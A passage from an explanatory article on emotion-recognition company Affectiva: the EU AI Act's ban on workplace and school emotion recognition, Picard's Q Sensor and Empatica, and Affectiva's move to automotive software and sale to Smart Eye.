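A law can also bind a company's competitors. McStay (2020) drew on more than 100 interviews with regulators, campaigners and companies interested in emotional data. He found a "weak consensus" on the need for privacy and urged governments to regulate while that consensus lasted.

The European Union later did so in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

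The Act's preamble gives both reasons discussed above. It says that emotion recognition is unreliable and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, which is why consent does not lift the ban.

| Use | Founders' position | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advertisements on volunteers | Allowed with consent | Allowed if the volunteers know about it |
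| Lie detection by police | Refused | Allowed under strict rules, where other laws permit it |
| Reading employees' emotions | Not ruled out if they consent | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Detecting bored students in class | Not ruled out if they consent | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Detecting drowsy drivers | Allowed with consent | Not covered by the ban |

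The founders were stricter than the EU about lie detection but more permissive about schools. El Kaliouby said on *Should This Exist?* that she was "especially excited" about education, where software could detect that a student was confused or bored and adapt the lesson. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidance on the ban, schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention.

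Under the same guidance, the exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent theft or to monitor staff stress in general. Job applicants have the same protection as employees, which is close to what Picard asked for in 2019.

The Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so an employer can fit a van with a camera-based drowsiness alarm. It can't use the camera to judge the driver's attitude, even with the driver's signed consent. The Act counts inferring happiness from a smile as emotion recognition, but not detecting the smile itself. An employer that used Affdex's joy score to judge its staff's mood would therefore be breaking the law, while one that only counted smiles might not be, even though Affdex's smile and joy scores were almost identical in the Göttingen test.

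## Why did Picard leave, and what became of Affectiva under Smart Eye?

Affectiva started with two products, Picard's Q Sensor and el Kaliouby's Affdex. It stopped selling the Q Sensor in 2013, the year Picard left, and built the rest of its business on reading faces.

### The Q Sensor

The Q Sensor was a wristband that measured skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. It grew out of earlier devices from Picard's group at MIT, including the galvactivator. According to MIT Media Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the galvactivator was never for sale, but so many people asked for one that the group developed a better sensor, which Affectiva turned into a product.

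The established way to measure skin conductance was to attach wires to a person's fingertips, which is impractical outside a laboratory. Affectiva said its wristband rivaled that method in accuracy. Research Live's *Affectiva launches emotional measurement wristband* gives the price as $2,000 and the battery life as 24 hours, and lists hospitals, universities and the marketing group Interpublic among the first clients. A second version could send its readings to phone apps in real time. Gullo, in *Affectiva releases Bluetooth-enabled emotional arousal sensor*, mentions a Stanford University team using it to design games that responded to the player.

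The wristband had a commercial use too. The restaurant chain Boston Market could not work out why customers who said they liked the food did not come back. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing Customers from Getting Stressed Out* describes how the chain hired a consulting company, which interviewed dozens of diners and had them wear Affectiva's sensors while they ate. Skin conductance rises with excitement as well as with stress, so the consultants still needed the interviews to tell whether a jump in the reading meant that a diner was enjoying the chicken or was annoyed by the queue.

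The Q Sensor wristband was hard to justify for market research because advertisers could measure faces far more cheaply. The 2014 advertising study measured the faces of more than 1,200 people at home through their own webcams. Giving each of them a Q Sensor at the same time would have cost about $2.4 million.

### Picard's departure

Picard's CV dates her time at Affectiva from April 2009 to April 2013. It then lists two other companies, Physiio and, from April 2014, Empatica.

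According to MIT News, Affectiva "changed course" towards software that measured emotions for market research, so Picard founded Physiio, in her words, "to help the technology grow in the medical space". Her comment explains why she started another company, but not whether she resigned from Affectiva or who decided to drop the Q Sensor.

Affectiva also changed course more gradually than this account suggests. It had been developing Affdex from the beginning, and WPP had invested in 2011. By 2013 the company was choosing between two existing products, and it chose the one advertisers wanted.

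MIT News's explanation for Picard's departure is that she wanted to develop the sensor for medicine, while Affectiva was moving towards market research. Picard cared a great deal about consent, but her later remarks suggest that she did not leave over ethics. In 2019 she praised Affectiva for turning away money from people who wanted to read emotions without consent, which she would be unlikely to do if she had left because the company took such money. El Kaliouby said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that she had learned perseverance from Picard and was grateful to her, though two founders can remain on good terms after disagreeing about strategy.

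### From stress to seizures

Picard discovered the wristbands' medical use by accident, before she left Affectiva. One of her undergraduate students borrowed some over the winter break to try on his autistic brother. One recorded a response so large that Picard did not believe it was real, and she could not reproduce it in her laboratory. But the student had kept a diary, which showed that his brother had had a seizure at that exact time.

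Physiio attracted the attention of a small Italian company, co-founded by Matteo Lai and Simone Tognetti, that made a wearable stress tracker. The two companies merged in 2014 to form Empatica, with Lai as chief executive. Picard co-founded Empatica, owns shares in it, sits on its board and works part-time as its chief scientist.

Empatica's wristband, Embrace, detects convulsive seizures and alerts a carer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for adults in January 2018 and for children aged six and over a year later. MedCity News reports on a trial in which 135 patients in epilepsy units wore an Empatica device while doctors monitored them with video and recordings of brain activity. Empatica says its algorithm detected every seizure in 272 days of data.

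That figure covers missed seizures only. A wristband that sounded the alarm every few minutes would also catch every seizure, and patients in a hospital unit probably move about less than people at home, which makes false alarms less likely. Even so, the researchers could check the wristband against brain recordings, which show whether a patient really had a seizure. No test of Affdex's emotion scores has had a comparable check, because no such recording exists for joy or anger.

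Empatica has kept to medicine since then. It replaced its seizure product with EpiMonitor in 2024, and in October 2025 it bought PKG Health, which specialises in measuring movement problems in people with Parkinson's disease. Picard received the 2026 IEEE Medal for Innovations in Healthcare Technology for her work on wearable affective computing, according to the MIT Media Lab.

In 2020, Picard's other company, Empatica, also accepted money from the US Army's medical research command to detect COVID-19 before symptoms appeared. Affectiva's refusal of the intelligence agency's offer is therefore best understood as an objection to surveillance and lie detection rather than to military work in general.

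### Affectiva turns to cars

El Kaliouby became chief executive of Affectiva on 25 May 2016, when the company also announced $14 million in new funding. It announced another $26 million in April 2019. With the earlier rounds, the announced funding adds up to nearly $60 million, but Affectiva gives its total as $53 million, so some of the money may have been announced twice.

The 2019 funding was meant largely for automotive work. Affectiva had launched its automotive product the year before and later worked with Hyundai Kia, Porsche and BMW. It also trained its software to detect more than faces, such as a phone in the driver's hand, a child seat, or the position of a passenger's body.

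Advertising remained important to the company. In September 2019 it hired Graham Page, a longtime Kantar executive, to run media analytics, and by late 2020 it had tested more than 100,000 advertisements.

Cars were a difficult market for a newcomer. El Kaliouby said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that once a carmaker chooses a supplier, it designs the supplier's software into a model for five to seven years and pays a royalty on every car. A company that loses the contract may have to wait years for another chance at that model. Carmakers also asked her team to freeze the software two years before a car went on sale, which she found frustrating in a field that changes so fast. A known weakness, such as Affdex's lower accuracy on older faces, could therefore remain in new cars for years unless the carmaker can update them remotely.

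### The sale to Smart Eye

Smart Eye, based in Gothenburg, already had the eye-tracking experience and carmaker contracts that Affectiva lacked. It had been developing eye tracking for more than 20 years, and its driver-monitoring systems check where drivers are looking and whether they are drowsy. By May 2021 it had 84 production contracts with 12 of the world's 20 largest carmakers, according to Smart Eye (2021).

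El Kaliouby met Martin Krantz, Smart Eye's founder and chief executive, in January 2020 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The two companies were competitors, but Krantz described his aim as bridging the gap between humans and machines, almost exactly the words Affectiva used. They first discussed how the companies might work together. After four months of almost daily video calls, Krantz asked whether Affectiva would consider being bought. El Kaliouby usually said no to such approaches, but this time she was interested.

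The companies announced the sale on 25 May 2021, five years to the day after she became chief executive. The price was $73.5 million. Korosec, in *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*, gives the terms:

| Part of the price | Value | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | about $6 million | On closing, in June 2021 |
| 2,354,668 new Smart Eye shares | $67.5 million | 2,015,626 on closing and 339,042 within two years |

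Affectiva's owners received about 92% of the price in Smart Eye shares, so their eventual return depended on how those shares performed. On paper, the company sold for about 39% more than the $53 million it had raised over more than a decade. That is a modest return for venture investors, who need a few very large successes to make up for the many companies that fail.

The companies merged mainly because carmakers were starting to move the driver-monitoring camera. It usually sits on or near the steering wheel, facing the driver, but from its new position on the rear-view mirror it can see the whole cabin. Smart Eye had experience in driver monitoring and contracts with carmakers, and Affectiva had software for recognising what everyone in the car was doing. Krantz said in the announcement that Smart Eye had "quickly recognized Affectiva as a major player to watch" as the market widened from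 the driver to the cabin.

Regulation was also creating demand for basic driver monitoring. European Union rules adopted in 2019 required new car models to be able to warn drowsy drivers from July 2022 and distracted drivers from July 2024. Neither warning requires emotion recognition, so Affectiva, which relied on that technology, had good reason to join Smart Eye, which specialised in tracking drivers' eyes.

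Smart Eye bought Affectiva for its work on cars, but it also gained offices in Boston and Cairo and Affectiva's advertising business, the part of the company that was already making money. In its announcement, Smart Eye credited Affectiva's media analytics with bringing in "significant incremental revenues and profit".

Later in 2021 Smart Eye also bought iMotions, through which many researchers had been using Affdex. iMotions' software lets a laboratory record facial expressions, eye movements and skin conductance together. The purchase gave Smart Eye a direct route to university and commercial researchers, who could now get its eye trackers and Affectiva's face reading from one group. It also put skin conductance measurement and Affdex in the same business again, eight years after Affectiva gave up the Q Sensor.

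### Affectiva inside Smart Eye

Affectiva says its technology is now part of Smart Eye's products for cars, while media analytics continues under the Affectiva name. iMotions' *Overview Affectiva* also describes the company as a member of the Smart Eye group. At the time of the sale, Affectiva said that 70% of the world's largest advertisers and 28% of the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's biggest companies, used its software. It now says the figures are 90% and 26%. Many of these companies use the software through research firms such as Kantar, and the percentages do not show how much any of them spends.

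El Kaliouby, one of the two people who had set Affectiva's limits, became Smart Eye's deputy chief executive after the sale. She later co-founded Blue Tulip Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups.

In 2022 she told the Lex Fridman Podcast what the combined company was working on. Its software could count the people in a car and recognise whether they were eating, drinking or smoking. If a parent left a baby behind in a car seat, the car could text the parent. It might also dim the lights and turn down the music when passengers in the back were falling asleep, or give more information about the route to someone nervous about a self-driving car.

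Sending the text message about the baby doesn't require guessing anyone's feelings, and few parents would object to it. Reassuring a nervous passenger depends on emotion recognition, but a mistake would do little harm. But both features require a camera that sees everyone in the cabin, so a carmaker could no longer satisfy the founders' consent rule by filming only the driver.

Smart Eye was also working on detecting drunk drivers. Working with the Swedish transport authorities, its researchers gradually got people drunk at a racetrack and recorded them in a car with a safety driver. El Kaliouby said that gathering data this way was expensive and would need to be repeated around the world, and that a reliable system would probably combine several kinds of sensor.

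A car that recognises a drunk driver could save lives, but it would also be recording evidence of a crime. It would be a safety device if all it did was refuse to start, but storing the reading or sending it to the police or an insurer would bring it much closer to the surveillance that the founders had turned down, even if the driver had accepted the terms when buying the car.

Some of the customers raise similar questions. In the 2021 announcement, Affectiva listed fleet managers and ride-sharing companies among the users of its car software, and their drivers may not feel free to refuse it. Smart Eye lists the US Air Force and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin among its customers and partners. Neither is evidence that Smart Eye broke the founders' limits, because a pilot, for instance, can agree to eye tracking in a simulator. But Affectiva's software now belonged to a company with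 a much wider range of customers than the advertisers and carmakers Affectiva had sold to on its own.

El Kaliouby said in the announcement that the two companies' values were complementary. Neither she nor Krantz mentioned consent, surveillance or lie detection in it. On its page about its place in the Smart Eye group, Affectiva promises "a focus on the ethical development and deployment of AI" but doesn't name any use that this would rule out.
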